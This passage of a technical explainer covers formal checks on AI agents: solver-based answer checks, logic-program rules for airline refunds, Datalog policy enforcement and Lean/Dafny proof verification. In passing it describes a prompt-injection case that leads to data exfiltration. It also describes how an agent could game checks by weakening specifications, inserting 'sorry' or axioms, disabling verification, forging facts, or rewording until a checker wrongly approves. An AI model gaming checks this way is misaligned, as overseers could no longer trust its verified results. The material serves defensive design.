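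ARc's precision was slightly higher than that of the model judges, at 94.4% against 92.4% for three unanimous votes. ARc made a third as many wrong approvals as the unanimous judges, but fewer than half as many correct ones. Without the repeated translation, its results were close to theirs. Most of ARc's advantage in soundness rate therefore seems to come from requiring the translations to agree, which cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct ones from 317 to 169.

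The policy model may also be useful without the solver. In a separate comparison, An and colleagues gave the LLM judges ARc's rules instead of the original document. The judges' soundness rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, but their recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

LINC had a higher soundness rate than ARc, but it produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, and Logic-LM produced none in 1,149. Both were designed for short puzzles, so policy documents were a hard test for them.

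ARc's recall of 14.9% means that it withheld approval from about 85% of the valid answers. An and colleagues regard these cases as deferrals, because the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to a person. That is reasonable if the airline has enough staff. In the paper's test, ARc's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, far below the "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" promised in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The announcement's figure may refer to something like the soundness rate. The abstracts of the paper and of an earlier version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) give the soundness rate but not the recall.

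The test has several weaknesses. Each item ran three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four items, and a handful of other items could have changed the ranking on precision. An and colleagues also created most of the invalid answers artificially, by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. For instance, "You can cancel if you are in business class and haven't flown" might become "You can cancel". They acknowledge that real models may make other kinds of errors. All but one of the researchers list AWS as an affiliation. Their extended test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly.

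### Vetting a real airline's policy

A smaller study tested how much human review improves the policy model. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy automatically, then had people revise a copy using ARc's tools. They tested both versions on 62 items, of which 44 were valid. The items were statements from the policy and questions and answers from a language model and from three people.

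| Policy model | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation only | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| After human vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting improved both measures, whereas requiring the translations to agree had improved one but worsened the other. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the reviewers ran some of the test items while revising and held back only about a third. Only 18 items weren't valid, which is too few for zero wrong approvals to show that the true error rate is close to zero.

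The revision took several person-hours. Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Other problems came from the translation. For example, two refund rules contradicted each other because the translation had missed an exception stated elsewhere in the document.

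### Revising rejected answers

An and colleagues also tested whether ARc's feedback helps a language model correct its answers. They collected customer-facing policies from six businesses and vetted the policy models. ARc initially found 9% of the model's answers valid. The model then used the feedback to rewrite the others, and after three rounds 46% were valid.

Most of the gain came from answers that had been satisfiable, which the model could often repair by adding a missing condition. If the agent writes "You are insured, so you can cancel", the two scenarios might differ only in the reason for cancelling. The agent can then write "You can cancel if you haven't flown and the reason is your health or the weather." Within five rounds, revision succeeded for 68.8% of satisfiable answers and 83.3% of invalid ones. It succeeded for only 24.6% of answers with ambiguous translations and none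 of the impossible ones. Rewriting the answer doesn't help much if the policy model lacks a variable or has two that overlap, so somebody has to fix the policy model.

The 46% refers to answers that ARc approved, and nobody independently confirmed that they were all correct. A model that keeps rewriting its answer until it is approved may eventually find a wording that the checker wrongly accepts. It can also gain approval by saying less. For example, "Business-class passengers who haven't flown can cancel" is valid but doesn't help someone in economy.

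Repeated revision seemed to affect ARc's approvals less than those of model judges. On the ConditionalQA items, ARc approved 10.5% of the answers at first and 23.6% after ten rounds of revision, while three model judges unanimously approved 23.8% at first and 77.6% after ten rounds. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source document. After the revisions, ARc approved an answer to one of them, and the model judges approved answers to nine.

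Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because of the three translations. ARc also needs the complete answer, so the chatbot can't display text as it writes. An answer revised three times needs four checks, which would take 20 to 60 seconds at that rate, plus the time for rewriting.

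## Checking decisions with logic programs

An airline has to pay or refuse a refund request based on its records, and its rules usually have exceptions. Logic programs suit such decisions because they treat whatever they can't derive as false, and their rules can hold "unless" something else is true. An SMT solver, by contrast, leaves the answer open when the facts in a message don't settle a question.

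### Facts, rules and derivations

Part of the airline's compensation policy could look like this:

```
complained(b7).
airline_cancelled(b7).
silver(b7).
elite(B) :- silver(B).
elite(B) :- gold(B).
may_compensate(B) :- complained(B), airline_cancelled(B), elite(B).
```

The first three lines are *facts* about booking b7: the customer complained, the airline cancelled her flight, and she is a silver member. The other lines are *rules*, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capital B stands for any booking. Two rules with the same conclusion are alternatives, so either silver or gold membership is enough.

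A *query* is a question to the program, such as `may_compensate(b7)`. The engine finds the rule with that conclusion, replaces B with b7, and tries to prove each condition in turn. The complaint and the cancellation are facts, and `elite(b7)` follows from `silver(b7)`. These steps form a *derivation*, which anyone can check line by line. To check a tool call, the airline turns it into a query and runs the call only if the query succeeds.

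Suppose the customer of booking b8 has also complained about a cancelled flight, but her membership record is empty. The engine can't derive `elite(b8)`, so it answers "no". An SMT solver with the same facts and rules would find that b8 may or may not qualify, because she could be a gold member and because a plain "if" allows other ways to be elite. The ↔ in the cancellation rule excludes other grounds by making the list complete, but the solver still needs a value for every fact.

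Logic programs apply the closed-world assumption inside rules as well. The condition `not flown(B)` succeeds if the engine tries to derive `flown(B)` and fails. This is called *negation as failure*, written `\+` in Prolog. As a result, a new fact can remove an old conclusion. For example, once the airline records a flown leg, the agent may no longer cancel the booking. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

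### A rule with an exception

When An and colleagues vetted Ryanair's refund policy, ARc exposed a conflict between two rules. Passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but passengers whom the airline denied boarding do. As plain implications, the rules are

$$\text{operated} \wedge \neg\text{travelled} \rightarrow \neg\text{refund} \qquad\qquad \text{denied\_boarding} \rightarrow \text{refund}$$

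If an airline turns a passenger away at the gate and the flight leaves without her, the first rule denies her a refund and the second grants one. No case satisfies both rules, so a solver would classify any answer about her refund as impossible.

Some systems settle such conflicts with a fixed priority. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which checks agents' actions against Datalog rules. If the rules derive both "allow" and "deny" for an action, FORGE blocks it. This priority is a cautious choice for dangerous tool calls, but here it would refuse refunds to the passengers the second rule is meant to protect.

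A human reader would treat the second rule as an exception to the first. A logic program can express that directly:

```
refund(B)    :- denied_boarding(B).
no_refund(B) :- operated(B), not travelled(B), not exception(B).
exception(B) :- denied_boarding(B).
```

The second line is a *default*, a rule that holds unless the engine can derive an exception. If the airline later decides to give refunds after a death in the family, it adds one rule for the refund and one for the exception, without changing the default.

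The table shows what the program derives for three bookings.

| Booking | Facts | `refund` | `no_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1: the customer overslept | The flight operated | Not derived | Derived |
| b2: the airline denied her boarding | The flight operated; denied boarding | Derived | Not derived |
| b3: the airline cancelled the flight | The airline cancelled the flight | Not derived | Not derived |

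Booking b3 shows why the program needs two separate conclusions. If it had only `refund`, the closed-world assumption would turn the third row into a refusal, although neither rule covers cancelled flights. With both conclusions, the checker can detect that no rule applies and pass the case to a person.

The derivation for b1 also serves as an explanation:

```
no_refund(b1)
    operated(b1)                   on record
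    not travelled(b1)              no record of travel
    not exception(b1)
        not denied_boarding(b1)    no record of denied boarding
```

The agent can explain this to the customer: "Your flight operated, and we have no record that you travelled or that we denied you boarding." A customer who was turned away at the gate then knows which record to dispute.

### Missing facts and invented ones

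Suppose the airline denied a passenger boarding, but the gate staff haven't recorded it yet. Her booking looks just like b1, so the program refuses the refund. Each step of the derivation is correct, but the program has treated a missing record as proof that she wasn't denied boarding.

One remedy is to apply the closed-world assumption only when the records are complete:

```
no_refund(B) :- operated(B), gate_record_closed(B),
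                not travelled(B), not exception(B).
```

Until the staff close the gate record, the program derives neither conclusion, and the request has to wait.

A missing fact can block an action or permit it, depending on how the rule uses the fact. One of FORGE's example rules blocks a protected call if there is no approval on record, so a lost approval only causes a delay. Another blocks an outgoing email if it contains sensitive data, so a lost "sensitive" label lets the email through. The airline should check what would happen if the fact behind each condition were missing and, where possible, make risky actions depend on a fact that somebody has to record.

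A false fact can be worse than a missing one. If the agent can add `denied_boarding(b1)` to the program, the customer who overslept gets a refund, and the derivation looks correct. Yu's gate prevents this by ignoring the model's claims. Other systems use a language model to supply some of the facts. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the policy is verified code, but a language model supplies its input values. *ActGov* (2026) uses the model only for narrow tasks, such as classifying where a parameter came from, rather than for the whole security decision. That makes errors easier to find, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong verdict.

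The airline can also record who reported each fact:

```
denied_boarding(B) :- reported(gate_system, denied_boarding, B).
```

A report from the agent then has no effect on the refund. The code that stores reports must fill in the sender's name itself, or the agent could sign as `gate_system`.

### Prolog and Datalog

Prolog starts from the query and works backwards, trying the rules from top to bottom. It is a general-purpose language, with lists and arithmetic, so it can express almost any check. But it can also run forever. Suppose the airline wants to handle linked bookings together, and links go both ways:

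```
linked(A, B) :- linked(B, A).
```

If b1 and b9 aren't linked, the query `linked(b1, b9)` leads to `linked(b9, b1)`, which leads back to `linked(b1, b9)`, and so on without end. The rule is true, but Prolog can't use it in this form. Many Prolog systems offer *tabling*, which stores earlier queries and detects this loop. No method detects every loop in a general-purpose language, so a Prolog checker needs a time limit, and the airline should treat a timeout as a refusal.

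A Datalog engine can work forwards instead. It applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. With 100 bookings there are at most 10,000 pairs to link, so the process has to stop. For a fixed set of rules, the time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

Datalog is well suited to permissions, which often depend on chains of any length. In FORGE's main example, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden malicious instruction, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to email somebody outside the company. These rules, slightly adapted, follow the influence of the document:

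```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The second rule refers to itself, so the label "tainted" passes from the document to everything that depends on it, however many steps later. Two similar rules do the same for secrets. The email depends on both files, so FORGE blocks it. A filter on tool names couldn't block this email without also blocking every other email, most of which are harmless.

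Datalog with negation normally requires that no conclusion depend on its own negation. A program that meets this condition is *stratified*, and it gives exactly one result for any set of facts. The default for denied boarding is stratified, because the engine can settle all exceptions before it applies the default. The following two rules are not:

```
refund(B)  :- owed(B), not voucher(B).
voucher(B) :- owed(B), not refund(B).
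```

If one rule gives a customer a refund when she doesn't get a voucher, and another gives her a voucher when she doesn't get a refund, Prolog would loop and a stratified Datalog engine would reject the program.

### Answer set programming

In answer set programming (ASP), the same two rules describe two acceptable outcomes. The engine looks for *answer sets*, which are sets of conclusions that justify themselves. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, give the standard test for a candidate set $S$:

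1. Delete every rule that contains `not a` for some $a$ in $S$.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
3. Accept $S$ if it satisfies the remaining rules and no smaller set inside it does.

Suppose the airline owes something for booking b4, and the candidate set is $\{\text{owed}, \text{refund}\}$. The voucher rule contains `not refund`, so step 1 deletes that rule. Step 2 shortens the refund rule to "refund if owed". The smallest set that satisfies this rule and the fact `owed` is the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set. The set with a voucher instead of a refund is an answer set for the same reason. A set with both payments fails because step 1 deletes both rules, leaving no rule to derive either payment. If the set has neither payment, step 1 deletes nothing and the shortened rules derive both, so that set also fails.

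A *constraint* is a rule without a conclusion, and it removes every answer set in which its conditions hold:

```
:- voucher(B), not accepts_voucher(B).
```

If the customer hasn't accepted a voucher, only the refund remains. A *choice rule* lets the engine pick a stated number of options, such as one new flight for each stranded passenger. To check an agent's rebooking plan, the airline adds the plan to the program and checks whether the program still has an answer set. If it doesn't, the engine can list rebookings that satisfy the constraints.

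ASP also has a second kind of negation. `not refund(B)` means that the engine can't derive a refund, while `-refund(B)` means that it can derive that no refund is due. The answer to a query can therefore be true, false or unknown. An answer set can't contain both `refund(b2)` and `-refund(b2)`. If the airline wrote its two conflicting rules with these conclusions and left out the exception, one contradictory booking would leave the whole program without an answer set. The engine then couldn't answer questions about any other booking, which is a good reason to check each booking separately.

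Defaults can also describe how a situation changes over time. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, use this rule to follow the events in short stories:

```
holdsAt(F,T+1) :- holdsAt(F,T), not terminatedAt(F,T), time(T).
```

A state F continues from one moment to the next unless something ends it. In one story, John carries a football until he drops it. The airline could use the same rule to keep a customer's confirmation in effect until she withdraws it. The condition `time(T)` restricts the rule to a finite list of moments. Without it, T+1 would produce new numbers forever.

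Most ASP engines begin by *grounding* the program, replacing each variable with every value it could take. That works for a few hundred bookings but can become very slow for amounts in cents. These engines also return an answer set without the reasons for it. s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a query as Prolog does, can handle conditions on numbers without listing every value. It can also print a justification for its answer as an indented tree or in English. The justification covers the `not` conditions too, with lines such as "there is no evidence that b1 was denied boarding". Like Prolog, s(CASP) can run forever on some recursive rules.

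### Logic programs or an SMT solver

Logic programs are the better choice for deciding individual cases from complete records, especially if the rules have many exceptions. They also handle chains of any length, which first-order logic can't define. Prolog is useful if the check has to work through lists or do other general computation, Datalog if the check must always finish, and ASP if several outcomes are acceptable and the airline wants to see them. s(CASP) is best when a customer or auditor needs to see the reasons.

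An SMT solver is better when some values are unknown. For example, the airline might ask whether any booking could lead to both `refund` and `no_refund`. ASP can search all combinations of a few true-or-false facts, but an SMT solver can also cover every possible fare and every number of minutes since booking. The airline can use both, testing the rules with the solver before deploying them and applying them to each request with the logic program.

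### Results with agents

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a test of FORGE on *τ²-Bench* with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted the 50 airline tasks four times with FORGE and four times without. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2's rate rose the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

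The gain seems to come from the blocked calls. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points, which accounts for the entire average gain of 6.8 points across all 150. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can correct the call and try again. In the retail tasks, where the models already succeeded 86.3% of the time, FORGE added only 1.1 points. Some of the airline rules depend on the customer's reason for cancelling, which FORGE extracts from the conversation, so it could still reach a wrong verdict if it misreads the reason.

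The same paper includes a test in which a team of agents looked for links between drugs and health outcomes. The Datalog rules required a supervisor's approval before an agent could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials, while with FORGE no unauthorized request went through. The agents answered every question correctly with and without FORGE. The rules controlled access to the data but did not check the medical conclusions.

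In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) use ASP to decide which tools an agent may install and which calls it may make. One of their example rules rejects any tool that can both run system commands and access the network. They tested the system on 16 tools, half of which contained hidden malicious code. The best version classified 88% correctly and had an F1 score of 0.86 for rejections. These figures imply that it admitted two malicious tools and rejected no harmless ones. Adding evidence from the tools' source code revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules then rejected more harmless tools.

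Ravindran and Deochake compared three ways of checking calls against the same policy and facts: ASP rules, conventional code with risk scores, and a language model. All three gave the correct verdict in all 20 test scenarios. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. The test is small, but it suggests that accuracy depends more on the content of the rules than on the method used to apply them. The reasons to use ASP here are that it gives the same verdict every time and that an auditor can read the rules behind it.

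### Asking a model to run a logic program

Whether a language model that can read a policy also needs a separate engine depends partly on how well the model can do the engine's work. Ren and colleagues tested this with 14 models on mostly synthetic programs of about 10 to 16 rules each. In the easiest task, a model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The best model, o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 98.2% on programs in ASP notation, but the average over all models and both notations was 68.8%. Most errors came from answering "unknown" when the program settled the question.

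Computing a whole answer set was much harder. On average, the models produced a correct one for 23.2% of the synthetic programs and 8.6% of the variants of 47 classic puzzles and planning problems. Negation was a large part of the difficulty, as the average was 56.1% for programs without negation and 19.4% for the rest. When asked to judge proposed answer sets, the models accepted 39% of those from which Ren and colleagues had removed a single fact.

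These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. But an ASP engine solves such small programs exactly, so the airline has little reason to use a model for this step. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can write a correct program, which is the harder part of checking a policy.

### Training a model to write Prolog

Mellgren and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog. They varied the prompt and the rewards, and tested each version on 375 problems with up to 20 attempts per problem. The most accurate version answered 89.9% correctly, but only 1.6% of its programs passed a check of their structure, because it did the reasoning in prose. Another version passed the structure check 94.7% of the time but answered only 66.9% correctly.

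A derivation explains an answer only if the program contains the reasoning. An agent could submit the one-line program `refund(b5, 388.96).`, and the engine would derive the amount in one step without using the fare or the fee.

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and the ability to audit the program, but their results suggest that it can be small. One version, in which the model was prompted to review its work and rewarded partly for structure, answered 87.7% of problems correctly and passed the structure check 91.5% of the time. It solved eight fewer problems than the most accurate version. However, the structure check is easy to pass because it requires only one arithmetic constraint and one rule or fact besides the final answer, so a program that passes may still leave out part of the reasoning.

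### Proving that a Prolog program works

A time limit stops a Prolog program that loops, but a proof can show before the program runs that it will not loop. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 work through the first 33 of a well-known set of 88 Prolog exercises. For each one, Claude wrote the program and its tests, then proved properties of the program in LPTP, a theorem prover for logic programs that checks every step of a proof.

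The first exercise is to find the last element of a list:

```
my_last(X, [X]).
my_last(X, [_|L]) :- my_last(X, L).
```

The last element of a one-element list is that element. For a longer list, the program drops the first element and looks at the rest. Claude proved, among other things, that

$$\forall x, l.\;\; \text{list}(l) \Rightarrow \textbf{terminates}\; \text{my\_last}(x, l)$$

The program always finishes if $l$ is a complete list, because each step shortens the list. It isn't guaranteed to finish if the list is unknown, because Prolog can keep generating longer lists. Claude also proved that every non-empty list has a last element and that it has only one. For a refund program, the corresponding proofs would show that every eligible booking gets an amount and that no booking gets two different ones.

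Claude solved all 33 exercises, and the researchers checked every file by hand. Each exercise took from 15 minutes to several hours, and the work produced 257 proved lemmas. Claude could usually state and prove routine properties such as termination by itself. The researchers almost always had to give hints for properties about what a program should compute, and sometimes they stated the whole property in English. In the hardest example, which splits a number into prime factors, they asked for proofs that the factors are prime, that their product is the original number, and that the list is unique.

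In a follow-up on 11 of the exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had direct access to LPTP and could revise their proofs until it accepted them. Gemini proposed a wider range of properties, but only Claude produced valid proofs.

The method is still far from ready for a real refund system. The proofs for about 150 lines of code run to about 11,800 lines. The exercises also use a restricted form of Prolog without built-in numbers, in which 2 is written as `s(s(0))`, the successor of the successor of zero. Writing a refund of $388.96 in cents this way would take 38,896 nested uses of `s`.

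## Checking proofs and programs that an agent writes

The prover that checked Claude's Prolog proofs handles one small language. Lean checks proofs in mathematics and proofs about programs written in Lean, while tools such as Dafny use an SMT solver to do most of the proving. With either kind of tool, an agent can write both the program and the proof without anyone having to trust the agent.

### How Lean checks a proof

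Suppose the airline wants a guarantee that the fare minus a fee, plus taxes, never exceeds what the customer paid. In Lean, the theorem and its proof take three lines:

```
theorem refund_le_paid (fare fee taxes : Nat) :
    fare - fee + taxes ≤ fare + taxes :=
  Nat.add_le_add_right (Nat.sub_le fare fee) taxes
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three natural numbers, which can stand for amounts in cents. The second line is the statement and the third is the proof. The library theorem `Nat.sub_le`, applied to `fare` and `fee`, gives fare − fee ≤ fare. `Nat.add_le_add_right` adds the taxes to both sides, which produces the second line exactly.

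The kernel checks that each library theorem applies to the values it receives and that the end result matches the statement. If a model swapped `fare` and `fee` in the proof, the inner step would give fee − fare ≤ fee. That doesn't lead to the statement, so Lean would reject the proof. An accepted proof covers every possible fare, fee and tax.

The model could also have written `by omega` as the last line. `omega` is a *tactic*, a program that searches for a proof, and it works on linear arithmetic. The kernel checks whatever proof the tactic finds, so a bug in `omega` can make the search fail but can't make a false theorem pass. Errors by a language model can't make a false theorem pass either, however the model searches for its proof.

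The kernel doesn't check whether the symbols mean what the airline intends. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 8 is 0. A theorem that fare − fee is never negative is therefore true even when the fee is larger than the fare, but a Python script with the same formula would return a negative amount in that case. Proving something about a real refund script requires a tool that models how the script's own language behaves.

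### Checking a refund function

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and researchers also use it to check agents' plans before they run. Here is a refund function with a cap, again in cents:

```
method Refund(fare: int, fee: int, taxes: int) returns (r: int)
  requires 0 <= fee <= fare && 0 <= taxes
  ensures 0 <= r <= fare + taxes
{
  r := fare - fee + taxes;
}
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition*, which the inputs must meet. The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, which the result must meet. They play the same roles as $P$ and $R$ in Hoare's notation, except that Dafny also requires a proof that the program finishes. To verify the function, Dafny replaces `r` in the postcondition with the expression that the code assigns to it:

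$$0 \le \text{fee} \le \text{fare} \,\wedge\, 0 \le \text{taxes} \;\rightarrow\; 0 \le \text{fare} - \text{fee} + \text{taxes} \le \text{fare} + \text{taxes}$$

The solver finds no counterexample, so the function passes. Without the condition 0 ≤ fee, it would find a counterexample such as a fee of −1,000 cents, which adds $10 to the refund. When verified code calls `Refund`, Dafny must prove that the inputs meet the precondition, but an agent's tool call comes from outside Dafny, so ordinary code has to test the inputs first.

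The solver needs more help with loops, because it can't try every possible number of passes. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$. The programmer, or the agent, supplies an *invariant*, a condition that is true before and after every pass. Here it is $s = i(i+1)/2$, where $s$ is the sum so far and $i$ is the last number added. The solver checks that the invariant holds at the start, when both are zero, and that one more pass preserves it. When the loop ends, $i$ equals $n$, so the invariant gives the correct total, $n(n+1)/2$.

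*P³* (2026) explains in its comparison of benchmarks that Lean needs an explicit proof or a script of tactics, whereas Dafny and Verus send their conditions to a solver. (Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language for low-level software.) Dafny's approach usually requires less writing, but the airline then has to trust the solver and the code that turns programs into formulas.

### A postcondition that a useless program satisfies

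The refund cap has a serious gap because it allows incorrect refunds. Dafny would still accept the function if its body were just `r := 0;`, which would give no customer a refund. For a fare of $412.60 and taxes of $38.25, the postcondition allows any of 45,086 amounts, from nothing to $450.85, while `ensures r == fare - fee + taxes` would allow only one.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn this into a test. Let $Q(x, y)$ be the postcondition for input $x$ and output $y$. The outputs that it allows are

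$$A(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}$$

A specification is *strong* if $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it contains more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, their tool generates a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the function's pre- and postconditions, not its body, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input.

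A failed proof doesn't show that the specification is weak, since the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. The tool then makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on sample inputs until one gives a different result from the original. One benchmark program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

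Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. That share is a poor guide to ordinary code, because the larger benchmark deliberately includes a weak specification for each problem. The errors in its labels are more informative, since 70.2% of the specifications labeled "strong" in its single-function files were weak. A language model had written those specifications on request. In the smaller benchmark, people assigned the labels and marked 19 weak specifications as strong among 218 functions.

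A weak specification can be correct, since the airline may want only a cap or may accept any route under a certain price. A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, `r == 85 * (fare + taxes) / 100` fixes exactly one amount for each ticket but doesn't match the policy.

Experts also leave such gaps in large systems. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet's specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once, so it still passed verification after the study's researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests. In a refund service, the same gap could let a customer who clicks twice receive two refunds.

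Agents that write the whole program may leave out the postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had shown only that they finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, not that they compute the right answer. Most did, judging by the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed. The example in the prompt had no postcondition, which probably explains many of the omissions.

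### What to inspect after a proof passes

A reviewer can skip the proof itself, which may run to thousands of lines, but has to inspect everything around it.

| What to inspect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The theorem statement or the pre- and postconditions | They promise less than the airline needs, or the agent weakened them to make the proof easier. |
| The definitions | A familiar name has an unexpected meaning, such as subtraction that stops at zero or an "eligible" test that is always true. |
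| Added axioms | The agent declared a fact true without proving it. |
| Unfinished steps | A placeholder such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny stands in for part of the proof. |
| The build environment | The agent changed a library or a setting, or the airline runs different code from the code that passed. |

Lean accepts a file that contains `sorry` and only prints a warning, so a successful build doesn't show that a proof is complete. The command `#print axioms refund_le_paid` is more reliable because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses, even if the `sorry` is in another file. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

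Breen and colleagues automate several of these checks for Dafny. Their system confirms that every original pre- and postcondition is still there, and rejects four constructs that bypass the proof, such as `{:verify false}`, which tells Dafny to skip verifying a function. A language model then looks for tricks that the fixed checks miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. This step has the usual weakness of a model judge. Silva and colleagues don't need it because they compare the submitted file byte for byte with the original, except in marked regions where the proof belongs.

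Contradictory preconditions are harder to notice. As with contradictory policy rules, every conclusion follows from them, so Dafny will accept any postcondition. Silva and colleagues test for this by adding the line `assert false` at the end. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other. The test can miss a contradiction that the solver doesn't find.

The reviewer should rebuild everything on a machine that the agent can't write to, with fixed versions of the checker and the libraries. The checker can have bugs too, and if Dafny compiles the program to Python, the compiler is also part of the trusted base.

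### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians normally check proofs by reading them, which is slow. In February 2026, after an internal model attempted ten research-level problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI was also publishing Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page collection of ten results, each with a Lean proof, and a reported count of zero for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step. A zero count rules out unfinished steps, but not added axioms or a Lean statement that differs from the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

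On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Many results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain errors. The number of manuscripts doesn't give a success rate, because one family can include several proofs of the same result.

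The warning proved justified within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Lean's kernel would catch a sign error in a formalized proof, unless the theorem statement had the wrong sign too. Experts still have to compare each formal statement with the paper's claim and judge whether the result is new. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

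### Benchmarks for code with proofs

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the system has to write. Some supply the specification and the code and ask only for the proof. Others supply only the specification, or only a description in English.

| The system writes | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The proof | DafnyBench, 782 programs | 92.7% |
| The code and the proof | LCB-Pro-Dafny, 250 competition problems | 56.4% |
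| The specification, the code and the proof | Part of VeriContest, 687 problems | 7.8% |

The first two results are from Breen and colleagues, whose system returns Dafny's error messages to the model and allows up to 20 attempts. On the competition problems, GPT-5.5 with a single attempt and no feedback reached 11.6%. Their system solved 75% of the easy problems but only 28% of the hard ones. The third result is from a system that Vempaty and colleagues built with Claude Opus 4.7. The tests use different problems, models and scoring, so the table doesn't measure how much difficulty each extra task adds. Still, writing the specification is probably a large part of the difficulty.

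In the third test, the evaluators checked the specification itself by turning its postcondition into a program and testing whether that program accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 attempts that had passed verification and the ordinary tests, 535 passed this check and the others in the benchmark. The best previously published score was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that the systems had different budgets and chances to repair their work.

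Both groups also ran verified programs on ordinary tests. Of Breen and colleagues' 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium problems, only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None of the failures was a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit the running time, so the system could use slow methods that are easy to prove correct. Translating the programs from Dafny to Python also slowed them down.

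Vempaty and colleagues compiled their programs to Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on VeriContest. In their system, the model writes both the specification and the program, so both can contain the same misreading of the task. Errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures.

### VeriGuard's verified policies

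An airline can also verify the code that decides whether an agent may act. In *VeriGuard*, a language model reads a safety request in English and writes a Python policy function with pre- and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most likely interpretation if no user is available. It then generates and runs tests, and the Nagini verifier tries to prove that the function meets its postconditions. If a step fails, the model receives the error and revises. The finished function checks each action before the agent takes it.

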